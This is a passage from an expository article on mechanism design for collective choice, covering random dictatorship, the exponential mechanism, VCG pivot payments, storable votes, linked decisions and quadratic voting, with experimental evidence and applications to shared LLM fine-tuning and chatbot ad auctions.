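| Voter 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

A rule that always secures at least 94% of the best welfare can't be truthful. In this example, it must secure at least 2.162, so A must win with a probability of at least 0.54. Voter 1 then gets at most 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.838. If voter 1 instead reports a value of almost 0 for A, the totals become about 1.6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, so the rule must secure at least 1.88. Any lottery that does this is worth at least 0.88 to voter 1, who therefore gains by understating the value of A.

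The guarantees weaken as the number of options grows. With m options, random dictatorship and picking an option at random both guarantee only a share of the best possible welfare proportional to 1/m. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found a rule that guarantees at least 0.37/m^(3/4). With probability ¾ it picks any option at random. Otherwise it draws a voter and picks at random from that voter's top √m options, which gives widely liked second choices a better chance of winning. For 10,000 options, this raises the guarantee from about 0.01% of the best possible welfare to 0.037%. They also prove that no truthful rule based on rankings, or on one random ballot, can guarantee a share that shrinks more slowly than 1/m^(2/3).

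These figures are for the worst possible preferences, and results may be better with real ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if utilities aren't rescaled, random dictatorship can lose almost all of the possible welfare when a few people feel strongly and a large majority leans slightly the other way. But in four sets of real choices, on topics such as kidney allocation and food donations, it lost only a limited part of the possible welfare.

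### When a lie gains almost nothing

A group could also settle for a rule under which people can sometimes gain by lying, but never much. Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar proposed such a rule, now called the exponential mechanism, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007). Everyone gives each option a score from 0 to 1. If T(i) is the total score of option i, the mechanism chooses i with a probability proportional to e^(ε × T(i)), where ε is a small positive number. Options with higher totals are more likely to win, and a larger ε makes the choice less random.

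Suppose Ben changes his report. Each total changes by at most 1, so each e^(ε × T(i)) grows or shrinks by at most a factor of e^ε. To get the probabilities, we divide these numbers by their sum, which also changes by at most a factor of e^ε. No option's probability can therefore grow by more than a factor of e^(2ε). If Ben's utilities lie between 0 and 1, his expected utility can't grow by more than this factor either. And since it was at most 1 to begin with, he gains at most

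e^(2ε) − 1,

which is about 2ε when ε is small.

Suppose a town has 3,000 people, with 1,000 each like Ada, Ben and Cleo, and ε is 0.01. If everyone reports honestly and we divide their ratings by 10, the totals are 1,700 for the garden, 1,500 for the playground and 1,400 for parking. The garden wins with 84% probability, and in a town ten times as large it would almost certainly win. No single resident can gain more than about 0.2 points on the original 10-point scale by lying, and the gain is usually far smaller. For example, a resident like Ben who reports 10 for parking and 0 for everything else gains about 0.0006 points.

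But the mechanism doesn't change which lies are worth telling. If Ben raises his score for an option slightly, the effect on his expected utility is proportional to

ε × (the option's probability) × (his utility from it − his current expected utility).

In a large group he should therefore give the top score to every option he likes better than the result he expects, and 0 to the rest. The same advice applies to summed scores without a lottery. If everyone in the town expects parking to win and follows this advice, the garden and the playground get 1,000 points each and parking gets 2,000. Parking then wins with a probability above 99.9%, as they expected. Each resident gains very little by exaggerating, but the garden would probably have won if everyone had scored honestly.

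Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish use a different standard in *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2019). They consider a person who knows how other people's reports are distributed, but not the actual reports. A mechanism meets their standard if, for any distribution in which every possible report has some chance of occurring, the gain from lying tends to zero as the number of participants grows. Their main applications are markets. An auction of many identical items fails the standard if each winner pays their own bid, because bidding below one's true value is worthwhile however many bidders there are. It meets the standard if all winners pay the same market-clearing price, because a single bidder in a large auction hardly affects that price and so gains little by lying.

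Adding up scores from 0 to 1 meets it too, but this is less reassuring than for the auction. In a large market, a bidder's own report still decides whether she gets an item, so she still benefits from being honest. A voter in a large election gains little from either lying or being honest, because her ballot will almost certainly not change the winner. In the rare cases where it could, she still does best to exaggerate.

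A tiny gain from lying may not tempt people if they have to work out a complicated lie, or if they have even a slight preference for honesty. But exaggerating on a rating scale only requires deciding which options to support, and filling in the form honestly takes just as much effort. People also vote in large elections despite having a minute chance of changing the result, so they evidently consider more than their expected personal gain. Someone who votes to help their side may exaggerate for the same reason.

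Organised groups are a bigger problem. If k people change their reports together, the limit on what each can gain rises to e^(2kε) − 1. With ε at 0.01, this exceeds the whole range of utilities once k reaches 35, so the guarantee no longer limits what members of a group that size can gain. A smaller ε would restore the limit but make the result more random. To keep the gain below 5% of the range even if all 2,000 residents like Ben and Cleo exaggerate together, ε would have to be about 0.00001. With honest reports, the garden would then win with a probability of 33.4%, barely more than if the town drew lots.

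## Charging people for their effect on the outcome

Without payments, a strategyproof choice between two options can depend only on who prefers which. With payments, a rule can also charge people for an option. Suppose one point of utility is worth one dollar to everyone, and Bo and Cy report −4 and −1 as before. The rule offers Ann a choice between B for free and A for $5. She will take A only if she prefers it by more than $5, so her choice depends on how strongly she feels. Bo and Cy together lose $5 worth of utility if A replaces B, so Ann takes A only when her gain exceeds their loss.

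### The pivot payment

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed this idea between 1961 and 1973, and economists call the general method Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, or VCG. Clarke's version, the pivot payment, is the best known. Everyone reports what each option is worth to them in money, and the rule picks the option with the highest total. Each person then pays

(the others' highest possible total) − (the others' total at the chosen option).

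Both totals come from the others' reports. If the group would have chosen the same option without a particular person, the two totals are equal and that person pays nothing.

To see why honesty is a dominant strategy, subtract this payment from the true value that a person gets from the chosen option. The result is

[own true value + the others' total at the chosen option] − (the others' highest possible total).

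The person can't affect the last term, because it depends only on what the others report. The terms in brackets add up to total welfare if we take the others' reports at face value. The rule chooses the option that maximises the person's reported value plus the others' reported total, so if the person reports honestly, it maximises the sum in brackets. No lie can leave the person better off than honesty, even if the others are lying.

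If Ann, Bo and Cy honestly report +6, −4 and −1, A wins by 1. Without Ann, B would have won by 5, so she pays $5 for a gain of $6. Bo and Cy pay nothing, because A would have won without either of them. Ann can't get A for less by lowering her report, since she pays $5 whenever she reports more than 5, and B wins if she reports less. If Bo exaggerates and reports −10, B wins, which is worth $4 to him, but he pays $5 because A would have won by 5 without him.

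The method works the same way with more options. If the courtyard ratings are in dollars, the garden wins with a total of $17. Without Ada, parking would have won and given Ben and Cleo a total of $12, while the garden gives them $7. Ada therefore pays the $5 difference, and she is still $3 better off than if parking had won. If Ben reports $10 for parking instead of $6, parking wins, but he pays $5 for an outcome worth only $2 more to him than the garden.

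A group that wants both honesty and the highest total has little freedom in setting payments. As Saijo and Yamato (2007) explain in *セキュア遂行* ("Secure Implementation"), economists proved in the 1970s that each person must receive the others' total at the chosen option, plus or minus an amount that the person's own report doesn't affect. The pivot payment subtracts the others' highest possible total, and other VCG payments subtract a different amount.

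### What a dollar is worth to different people

The pivot payment maximises the total amount that people are willing to pay. This is the same as maximising welfare only if a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Suppose instead that a point of utility is worth $100 to Bo and Cy but only $50 to Ann, who is poorer. Their honest reports are then +$300 for Ann, −$400 for Bo and −$100 for Cy, which add up to −$200. B wins, although A would give 1 point more welfare.

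The group could correct this by counting Ann's dollars double. Her report would then count as $600 and A would win. She would pay $250, half of what Bo and Cy lose, and she would still do best by reporting honestly. But everyone would want their own dollars to count double, so the group would have to base the weights on something other than people's reports. Tax records might help, though income is only a rough guide to how much a dollar matters to someone. Schemes that give everyone an equal budget of votes instead of using money avoid the problem of unequal wealth.

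The proof that people do best by reporting honestly also assumes that what a person would pay for an option doesn't depend on how much money they have left. This is reasonable for small charges but less so for ones that would noticeably change how someone lives.

### Why the group can't simply hand the money back

Choosing A instead of B raises welfare by 1 point, but Ann has to pay $5. If that money leaves the group, the three are $4 worse off in total than if they had chosen B without asking anyone.

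Dividing the $5 equally, so that each person gets $1.67, gives Bo a reason to exaggerate again. If he reports −4.9 instead of −4, A still wins, but Ann's payment rises to $5.90 and Bo's share to $1.97.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no scheme avoids this problem entirely. If a group always picks the option with the highest total and makes honesty a dominant strategy for all possible values, its payments can't always sum to zero. With two people, the proof is short. Let a and b be the amounts by which they prefer A to B, and let M(a, b) be the value of the right decision, which is a + b if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Each person must receive the other's value for the chosen option plus an amount that depends only on the other's report. The two payments therefore add up to

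M(a, b) + f(a) + g(b)

for some functions f and g. If this sum is always zero, M(a, b) must equal −f(a) − g(b). But then M(1, 1) + M(−1, −1) would have to equal M(1, −1) + M(−1, 1), because both sides contain the same four terms. The left side is 2 and the right side is 0.

The group can give the money to an outsider with no say in the decision, such as a charity. In a large group the sums are usually small anyway, because one person's report rarely changes the outcome.

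### Balancing the budget with average charges

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that a group can keep all the money it collects if it settles for Bayesian incentive compatibility. Their expected-externality mechanism charges each person for the average effect of their report on the others, calculated from shared beliefs about the others' preferences. Because this charge doesn't depend on what the others actually report, they can receive the money without gaining a reason to lie.

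Suppose Ida prefers A to B by $6 or $2, and Jon prefers B to A by $4 or $1. Each knows their own preference and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. Ida pays Jon his average loss when A wins, and Jon pays Ida her average loss when B wins.

| Report | How often A wins | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Ida prefers A by $6 | always | $2.50 |
| Ida prefers A by $2 | half the time | $0.50 |
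| Jon prefers B by $4 | half the time | $1.00 |
| Jon prefers B by $1 | always | nothing |

If Ida's true preference is $6, she averages $3.50 after her charge by being honest and $2.50 by claiming $2. If it is $2, she averages a gain of $0.50 by being honest and a loss of $0.50 by claiming $6. Jon also does best by being honest, by the same kind of calculation. In general, the charge makes each person's average payoff equal to average total welfare plus a term they can't affect, so the proof for the pivot payment also works with averages.

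However, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. If Ida's true preference is $6 and she finds out that Jon has reported $1, she can claim $2. A still wins, and she pays $0.50 instead of $2.50. The mechanism also requires the organisers to know how likely each possible preference is, and it assumes that people's preferences are independent of one another. These are strong requirements for a one-off decision among people who have never voted together.

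### Refusal and collusion

Nobody loses by taking part in a pivot-payment vote if they will have to live with the result anyway. A person can claim to be indifferent, which leaves the decision to the others and avoids any charge, and honesty is at least as good as any other report. But someone may still prefer that the group made no decision. *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which two participants split the cost of a project equally. The project costs 20 and is worth 9 to one participant and 13 to the other. It goes ahead because the total value is 22, and the participant who values it at 13 pays a further 1 for having changed the outcome. That participant still gains 2, but the other pays 10 for something worth 9 and would refuse if possible.

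The expected-externality mechanism doesn't solve this problem. If B is the status quo and Jon prefers it by $4, he loses $2 on average because A sometimes wins, and he also pays a $1 charge. He gets back only $1.50 on average from Ida, so he would rather veto the procedure.

People can also gain by lying together. If Bo and Cy both report −10, B wins by 14 points. B would still win if either report were removed, so neither of them pays anything. Cy has no reason to break the agreement, because he already gets the option he prefers for free. If he went back to reporting −1, though, Bo would have to pay $5.

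In practice, such agreements may depend on whether people can talk. In the 2013 laboratory study *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, groups chose between alternatives, some of which set one part of the group against the other. All participants knew one another's preferences, and one subgroup had a simple way to collude. There was little collusion when members couldn't communicate, and it became more common only when they could discuss their plans explicitly.

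### Laboratory tests

Honesty is provably a dominant strategy, but people may not notice this. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, explained the rule to groups of five or ten people who knew only their own assigned values. Fewer than 10% of bids were honest, according to Homma and colleagues' review of the experiments. Attiyeh and colleagues concluded that the method didn't deserve further practical consideration, but they couldn't explain why it had failed.

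Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suggested that people misreport because they find it hard to see that honesty is the one policy that never does worse than any other. In any particular situation, many false reports do just as well as the truth. When Bo and Cy are honest, for example, Ann gets the same result by reporting 6, 60 or 600, and exaggerating can hurt her only in other situations. In their experiment, 16% of bids were honest when participants knew only the rule, and 47% were honest when participants also had tables showing the payoff from each combination of reports.

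Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, tested this explanation by comparing the pivot payment with another VCG payment that penalizes nearly every false report. Students in Tokyo and at Purdue University in the United States worked in pairs and saw only payoff tables, not the rule behind them. Under the second payment, as Saijo and Yamato describe it, the quantity chosen was the average of the pair's two reported targets. Each person lost the squared distance between that quantity and their own target, and also paid the squared distance between it and the other person's reported target. Misstating a target by d therefore lowers a person's payoff by d²/2, whatever the other person reports, so the charge removes the incentive to exaggerate that averaging otherwise creates.

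| Experiment | What participants saw | Honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Attiyeh and colleagues, pivot payment | the rule | under 10% of bids |
| Mori and Kawagoe, pivot payment | the rule | 16% of bids |
| Mori and Kawagoe, pivot payment | the rule and payoff tables | 47% of bids |
| Cason and colleagues, pivot payment | payoff tables | 50% of pairs |
| Cason and colleagues, averaging with a charge | payoff tables | 81% of pairs |

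The last two rows count pairs in which both people reported their true value or, under the pivot payment, a neighbouring number that was always just as good.

The pivot payment led to better decisions than these rates would lead one to expect. In Cason and colleagues' experiment, one participant valued a project at 8 and the other at −6, so it should have gone ahead. It went ahead in 150 of 180 cases, including 60 in which at least one person was dishonest but neither could have gained by changing their own report. Only one pair reached an equilibrium in which the project failed, although the payoff tables contained 165 of these equilibria and 162 in which it went ahead.

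As a group, the participants also had little reason to want the right decision. The project was worth 2 in total, but the person who valued it at 8 had to pay 6 for imposing it on the other. That money left the experiment, so together they were 4 worse off than if the project had not gone ahead.

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) propose a stricter standard, secure implementation, which requires that honesty be a dominant strategy and that every other equilibrium also lead to the right outcome. Averaging with a charge meets this standard when people can choose any quantity and their losses are squared distances. But when there is a fixed list of options and people may value them in any way, Saijo and Yamato report that no method can meet the standard and always choose the option with the highest total. So the clearest laboratory success doesn't carry over to choices like the courtyard.

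*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2015) offers another explanation of why people miss dominant strategies. A strategy is "obviously" dominant if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any alternative, starting from the point where the choices diverge. People can recognise such a strategy without working through the cases one by one. Honest reporting under pivot payments fails this test. If Ann honestly reports 6, at worst she gains nothing, while if she reports 60, at best she gets A for free and gains $6. To see that the lie is a mistake, she has to compare the two reports for each thing that Bo and Cy might do.

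A rule can also work better than a simpler one even if many people misunderstand it. Homma and colleagues compared pivot payments with voluntary contributions, where each person offers some money and the project goes ahead if the offers cover its cost. When participants knew each other's values, voluntary contributions gave them larger gains and left them worse off less often. The published version of *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* reports no significant difference in how often the two methods led to the right decision. An early draft by Homma, Wakayama and colleagues (2017) also includes participants who didn't know each other's values, which is more realistic for a large group. For these participants, pivot payments led to the right decision significantly more often, although voluntary contributions still did better at leaving nobody worse off.

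### Groups that share a language model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the pivot payment to organisations that share one language model, such as hospitals in a city that have different specialisms but find it too expensive to train a model each. In its "RLHF Game", each group reports its size and a reward model. The developer trains the shared model to maximise the sum of the groups' average scores, weighted by group size, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the initial model. Scores can't be negative, and either each group's highest score must be 1 or its scores must add up to 1.

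These limits don't prevent exaggeration. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one careful and one funny, and the initial model gives each half the time. One group scores the careful answer 1 and the funny one 0.5, while the other group has the opposite scores. Both groups have one member. With a common form of the penalty, known as KL divergence, the trained model's chance of giving an answer is proportional to

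(its chance under the initial model) × e^(its total reported score).

If both groups are honest, both answers have a total of 1.5 and the model stays at 50% for each. If the careful group claims the funny answer is worth 0 to it, the careful answer's chance rises to 62%. The group can't raise its score for the careful answer, but it can widen the gap by lowering its score for the funny one.

Sun and colleagues prove that when there is no charge, a group always gains from this kind of lie, as long as its scores aren't all equal and its lowest true score is above 0. If its lowest score is 0, the group can still usually gain by changing some of its other scores. Their proof covers many common penalties, and they argue that the exceptions are rare.

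Their solution is to charge each group

(the others' best result if training ignores this group) − (the others' result under the final model),

where a result is the others' total value minus the penalty for drift. The penalty works like an extra participant who prefers the initial model and whose preferences everyone already knows. Here is how the charge affects the careful group in the two-answer example.

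| | Honest report | Polarised report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the careful answer | 50% | 62% |
| Value to the careful group | 0.750 | 0.811 |
| Charge | 0.031 | 0.122 |
| Value after the charge | 0.719 | 0.689 |

The lie still changes the model in the group's favour, but the higher charge more than cancels the gain. A group can't gain by overstating its size either. Sun and colleagues show that, for common penalties such as KL divergence, any other payment rule that encourages truthful reports differs from theirs only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect. If the developer never pays the groups, Sun and colleagues' rule sets the lowest possible charge.

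The developer may work with an inaccurate version of a group's reward model. If no score is wrong by more than ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences, because the error can change the model's average value to each member by at most ε when the group is honest and by at most ε when it lies. With five members and an error of at most 0.02, the limit is 0.2, while the group's total value can be as high as 5.

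The main practical obstacle is that the developer needs an extra training run for every group, to find out what the model would have been like without it. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can use checkpoints saved during the main training run, but these depend on the group's own report, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. Alternatively, the developer can train the comparison models for a shorter time. This preserves the incentive to be honest, but the developer may sometimes have to pay a group.

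Sun and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2 7B, a small open model. They simulated one group that valued harmless answers and another that valued humour, with 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To save computing, they trained one model for each goal, blended the two in different proportions and chose the best blend from this fixed set. A group could lie by multiplying its reported size or by polarising its preferences, for instance by reporting twice its own scores minus the other group's. Both kinds of lie gave the group a model it liked better, but after the charge, neither left it better off than honest reporting in any of the three splits.

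In another simulation, a group of 4 cared about helpfulness, a group of 5 about harmlessness and a group of 3 about humour. The helpfulness group varied the size it reported, while the other groups reported honestly.

| Reported size (true size 4) | Value to the group | Charge | Value after the charge | Total value to all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.51 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
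| 6 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Without a charge, the group would report a size of 12 and get the model it likes best, and the total value would fall from 6.94 to 4. With the charge, the group would pay more for this lie than the model is worth to it. Reporting 6 does no harm because it leads to the same blend as the honest report.

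The pivot payment makes honesty optimal whenever the developer picks the best model from a fixed set, so these tests could hardly have favoured lying after the charge. They mainly show that, without the charge, simple lies can change a real model enough to be worthwhile. No people took part, so it is still unclear whether real organisations would recognise that honesty is their best policy. Organisations would probably have more time and better advice than students in a laboratory, but they would also find it easier to agree on a joint lie.

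### Advertisers who pay to influence replies

Advertisers are used to paying for influence, so they may be a more natural case for charges than members of the public. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, design an auction that runs each time someone asks a chatbot a question. In their example, a user wants to learn a musical instrument online, and a company that offers lessons and another that sells instruments both want the reply to mention them. Each advertiser scores possible replies. The ideal chance of a reply is proportional to

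(its chance under the ordinary model) × e^(its total score / τ),

where a larger τ keeps the replies closer to what the ordinary model would have written.

The platform can't calculate this ideal for all possible replies, and if it approximates, the pivot payment may no longer make honesty the best strategy. Under that payment, an advertiser's payoff is the total welfare of the chosen outcome plus a term it can't affect. The advertiser can therefore gain by lying if an imperfect search would miss the best outcome given its honest report but find it given a false one.

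Soumalias and colleagues avoid this with an auction called MOSAIC. The platform generates a few candidate replies, collects the advertisers' scores for them, and draws one reply using the formula above, with a correction for how it generated the candidates. It then calculates payments for this particular lottery, using a method that Jean-Charles Rochet published in 1987. These payments make honesty a dominant strategy even if the platform has generated only a few poor candidates.

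For example, suppose there are two candidate replies, τ is 1, and an advertiser values the reply that mentions it at 3 and the other at 0. Without this advertiser, the first reply would have a 10% chance of being chosen.

| Advertiser's score for the first reply | Its chance | Average value | Average payment | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | 69% | 2.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 98% | 2.93 | 2.15 | 0.78 |

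By doubling its score, the advertiser almost guarantees a mention, but the extra chance costs more than it is worth.

The guarantee assumes a given list of candidate replies. In the more effective version of MOSAIC, advertisers supply short descriptions of themselves, which the platform uses to generate replies that mention the advertisers. The platform has to check these descriptions separately, because the payments don't give advertisers a reason to make them accurate.

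Staying out of the auction can also hurt an advertiser, for instance if the reply recommends a competitor. Soumalias and colleagues prove that they can't guarantee every participant a gain while keeping the auction truthful and letting it approach the ideal as the number of candidates grows. Instead, they guarantee that an advertiser who scores every candidate at zero or higher won't lose on average. An advertiser who scores them all at zero pays nothing.

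They tested MOSAIC with Llama-2 7B on 50 questions, each with two invented advertisers and 25 random starting points. Four candidate replies from a model that knew about the advertisers came closer to the ideal than 20 from the ordinary model. With 20 candidates from the informed model, MOSAIC almost matched their estimate of the ideal, using about five times the computation of a normal reply. The advertisers gained on average and the platform earned revenue. The participants were simulated, as in Sun and colleagues' tests, so the experiment didn't test whether real advertisers would work out that honesty was best.

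The person who asked the question doesn't report any preferences in this auction. Soumalias and colleagues treat a reply as useful to the user if the ordinary model would be likely to write it, and τ determines how much this usefulness counts relative to the advertisers' scores. The platform chooses τ, and the payments give it no reason to choose the value best for the user.

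## Giving each person a limited stock of influence

A group that decides several issues can limit each person's influence instead of charging money. Everyone gets the same number of votes to spread over all the issues, so Ann can't use the same vote on two issues. She can still put a lot of weight on a single issue, but she can't vote as if every issue matters enormously to her. Differences in income also don't affect how much influence people have.

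The economist Alessandra Casella proposed a simple version called storable votes. People get one regular vote per issue and a few bonus votes to add wherever they like. Suppose Mia and Tom run a shop together and disagree about opening on Sundays and about repainting the front. The table shows how much each of them values getting their way on each issue.

| | Sunday opening | Shopfront |
|---|---|---|
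| Mia | 80 | 30 |
| Tom | 20 | 60 |

With one vote each per issue, Mia and Tom tie on both issues. If they toss a coin to settle each one, Mia gets 55 on average and Tom gets 40. If each also has two bonus votes, Mia uses hers on Sunday opening and Tom uses his on the shopfront, and each wins that issue by 3 votes to 1. Mia then gets 80 and Tom gets 60, so their total rises from 95 to 140.

Mia does best to put both bonus votes on the issue worth 80, whatever Tom does. They have four votes each, so if she casts more than he does on one issue, she must cast fewer on the other. She therefore wins exactly one issue or ties on both.

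*Qualitative Voting* (Hortala-Vallve, 2007) analyses a similar scheme in which people divide their votes among all the issues at once. In its model, two people vote on two issues, each of which matters to a person either a lot or a little, with all combinations equally likely. In this setting, no truthful rule without payments gives people more on average than this scheme does. The result extends to three people if strong and weak preferences are different enough. But it depends on people knowing little about one another. If Mia knew that Tom also wanted to open on Sundays, she would move her bonus votes to the shopfront, although she cares less about it.

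The votes also show only which issue matters more to each person, so Mia would vote the same way if both of her numbers were ten times as large. Hortala-Vallve accepts this limitation in exchange for honest votes.

### Storable votes in the laboratory

*An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested the idea with 182 students in groups of two, three or six. Each group voted on two or three proposals in turn. A computer assigned each student a value of up to 100 for or against each proposal, but showed it only when that proposal came up. In a pair with two proposals, a student should therefore use both bonus votes on the first proposal if its value is above the average of 50, and otherwise save them for the second.

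The experimenters measured how much of the possible gain over random decisions each method captured. Compared with ordinary voting, storable votes captured 38 percentage points more in pairs and 4 points more in groups of six, but 3 points less in groups of three. Pairs gained most because ordinary voting leaves them deadlocked whenever they disagree. Three people never tie, so majority voting already works well for them. Storable votes can make things worse if someone who barely cares about the last proposal uses saved votes to outvote the other two.

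Few students followed the theoretically best strategy. Most commonly, they cast one vote when a proposal was worth little to them, two when it was worth a moderate amount and three when it was worth a lot. When two people vote on two proposals, casting two votes is never the best choice for an individual, but if both do so for proposals they value moderately, they can expect to capture 44% of the possible gain instead of 37%. Overall, the students obtained 93% of the available improvement over ordinary voting. They only had to follow the intuitive idea of spending more votes on what mattered more to them, whereas the pivot payment required people to recognise that honesty was optimal.

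Storable votes can also help a permanent minority, which would otherwise lose every vote. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008) show in *Minorities and Storable Votes* that the minority can occasionally win by saving its votes. The majority can usually outvote the minority, so the minority wins only when it cares strongly about an issue and the majority doesn't. In their experiments, minorities won as often as the theory predicted.

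### Linking many similar decisions

Over a long series of similar decisions, a budget can reveal more than which issue someone cares about most. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) gives an example in which two people repeatedly choose between options a and b. For each decision, each person's preference for b over a is −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability. The group wants to choose the option with the higher total and toss a coin to break ties. With only one decision, a person whose value was 1 would report 2.

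Their mechanism uses the known frequency of each value, which is a quarter. Each person reports a value for every decision but must use each of the four values equally often. With 100 decisions, for example, a person must report 2 exactly 25 times. The group then adds up the reports for each decision as if they were true.

Suppose Ida's true values are 2 for one decision and 1 for another. If the other person's four possible reports are equally likely, a report of 2 gives Ida an 87.5% chance of getting b, and a report of 1 gives her a 62.5% chance.

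| Ida's reports | Her average value from the two decisions |
|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (honest) | 2.375 |
| 2 and 2 | 2.625 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.125 |

Without a budget, Ida would report 2 on both decisions. The budget lets her report an extra 2 only if she gives up a 2 on another decision. If she gives it up on the decision where her true value is 2, she has swapped the two reports and loses 0.25 on average.

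The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose the target rule is efficient, meaning that no other rule would give someone more on average without giving someone else less. Rearranging a person's reports doesn't change how often each value appears, so on average the others are unaffected. If a rearrangement made this person better off, building it into the rule would help them without hurting anyone else, so the original rule would not have been efficient.

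The budget does force some lies. If Ida's true value is 2 in 29 of the 100 decisions, she must misreport at least four of them. But as the number of decisions grows, her true frequencies get closer to the expected ones. With K decisions, the share of forced lies is at most of the order of 1/√K, so having a hundred times as many decisions cuts this bound to about a tenth. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that every equilibrium approaches the target average payoffs and that the gain from any manipulation, even by a coalition, tends to zero. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the definition of an approximately truthful report, but the theorem still holds.

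The theorem assumes that preferences are independent across people and across decisions, and that the value of one decision doesn't depend on the result of another. When the decisions are made in sequence, people must also care enough about the later ones. The most demanding requirement is that the organisers know how often each value occurs. If Ida feels strongly about 80 of the 100 decisions but the budget allows only 50 strong reports, she must understate her preference 30 times. Ida also can't use her reports to show that she has more at stake overall than the other person. The organisers would have to know this beforehand and give her a list of larger values.

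### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting doesn't require the organisers to know these frequencies. In the original version, people buy votes with money, and v votes cost v² dollars. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. Suppose getting her preferred option is worth u dollars to a voter, and each vote has the same small chance p of changing the result. Her expected gain is

p × u × v − v².

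The slope of this expression is p × u − 2v, so she does best to buy

v = p × u / 2

votes. The number of votes is therefore proportional to the intensity of her preference. If she buys twice as many, the extra cost uses up her entire expected gain.

If Ann, Bo and Cy all had the same belief about p, then with preferences of +6, −4 and −1 they would buy 3p, 2p and 0.5p votes. A would win, as it should. Other prices give too much or too little weight to strong preferences.

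| Price of v votes | Votes are proportional to | Ann's votes for A : others' votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | u² | 36 : 17 | A |
| v² | u | 6 : 5 | A |
| v³ | √u | 2.4 : 3 | B |

At a price of v^1.5, A would win even if Ann's preference were only 4.5, although B would then be better for the group. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) notes that when voters agree on the chance that an extra vote matters, only a quadratic price leads to the utilitarian choice.

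Most practical versions replace money with credits. Suppose Rosa gets 49 credits for three issues, which matter 6, 3 and 2 points to her. If a vote is equally likely to matter on each issue, she does best to buy 6, 3 and 2 votes, which cost 36 + 9 + 4 = 49 credits. In general, a person should cast

√(credits) × u / √(sum of the squares of all their u's)

votes on an issue worth u to them. This rescales everyone's preferences to the same total size, much as variance normalisation does.

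People also have a reason to cast more votes in close contests. If a vote on Rosa's 2-point issue is four times as likely to matter as a vote on either of the others, she should cast about 4, 2 and 5.4 votes, with the most going to the issue she cares about least.

### Large groups and rare extremists

Even when people pay with money and vote on a single issue, p isn't quite the same for everyone. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, nevertheless prove that as the number of people N grows, quadratic voting's expected welfare loss relative to the utilitarian choice shrinks to zero as a share of what is at stake. In their model, everyone's values are drawn independently from a distribution with fixed upper and lower limits, and people know both the distribution and their own values.

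If the two sides are balanced on average, everyone buys votes almost in proportion to their values. If the distribution of values favours A and a small lead is enough to win outright, nearly everyone still does so, but a rare opponent of A may buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. One person can do this because A's supporters each buy fewer votes as their number increases, which keeps A's lead near a constant. A much smaller lead would make it worthwhile for many opponents to reverse it, while with a much larger one nobody's vote would matter and A's supporters would stop buying.

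The lead therefore settles where only people with nearly the strongest possible opposition to A would pay to overcome it. Such a person knows that a large enough purchase will change the result, so her p is very different from everyone else's. The chance that the group contains such a person is roughly proportional to 1/N, and her effect on average welfare approaches zero as the group grows.

In large elections, however, the numbers are so small that the calculation may not describe real behaviour. If a vote has a one-in-a-million chance of mattering, someone for whom the result is worth $10,000 should buy 0.005 votes, at a cost of one four-hundredth of a cent. Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, argue that the votes people cast may differ greatly from these predictions. People who vote out of duty or to express themselves may decide how many votes to buy for the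 same reasons.

### Surveys, simulated referendums and real uses

Much of the evidence on quadratic voting comes from surveys in which the answers have no consequences. In *Quadratic voting in the wild* (2017), Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues asked Americans about ten policies, including the minimum wage and abortion. They randomly assigned people to a quadratic survey with 100 credits, a seven-point Likert scale from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor", or the Likert scale followed by the quadratic survey. About 1,050 to 1,100 people completed each version.

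| | Seven-point scale | Quadratic survey |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 68% | 65% |
| Average time spent voting | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Average number of revisions | 1 | 5 |
| Average rating of the experience, out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Among people who took both surveys, 13.1% gave an extreme answer to at least eight of the ten questions on the seven-point scale. Only 7.2% expressed strong views on that many questions in the quadratic survey, where Quarfoot and colleagues counted three or more votes as strong. Among people with strong views, those who cast more votes for a policy were more likely to ask how they could take action on it. But unusually few people cast no votes on an issue, perhaps because some spent their last credits on issues they didn't care about.

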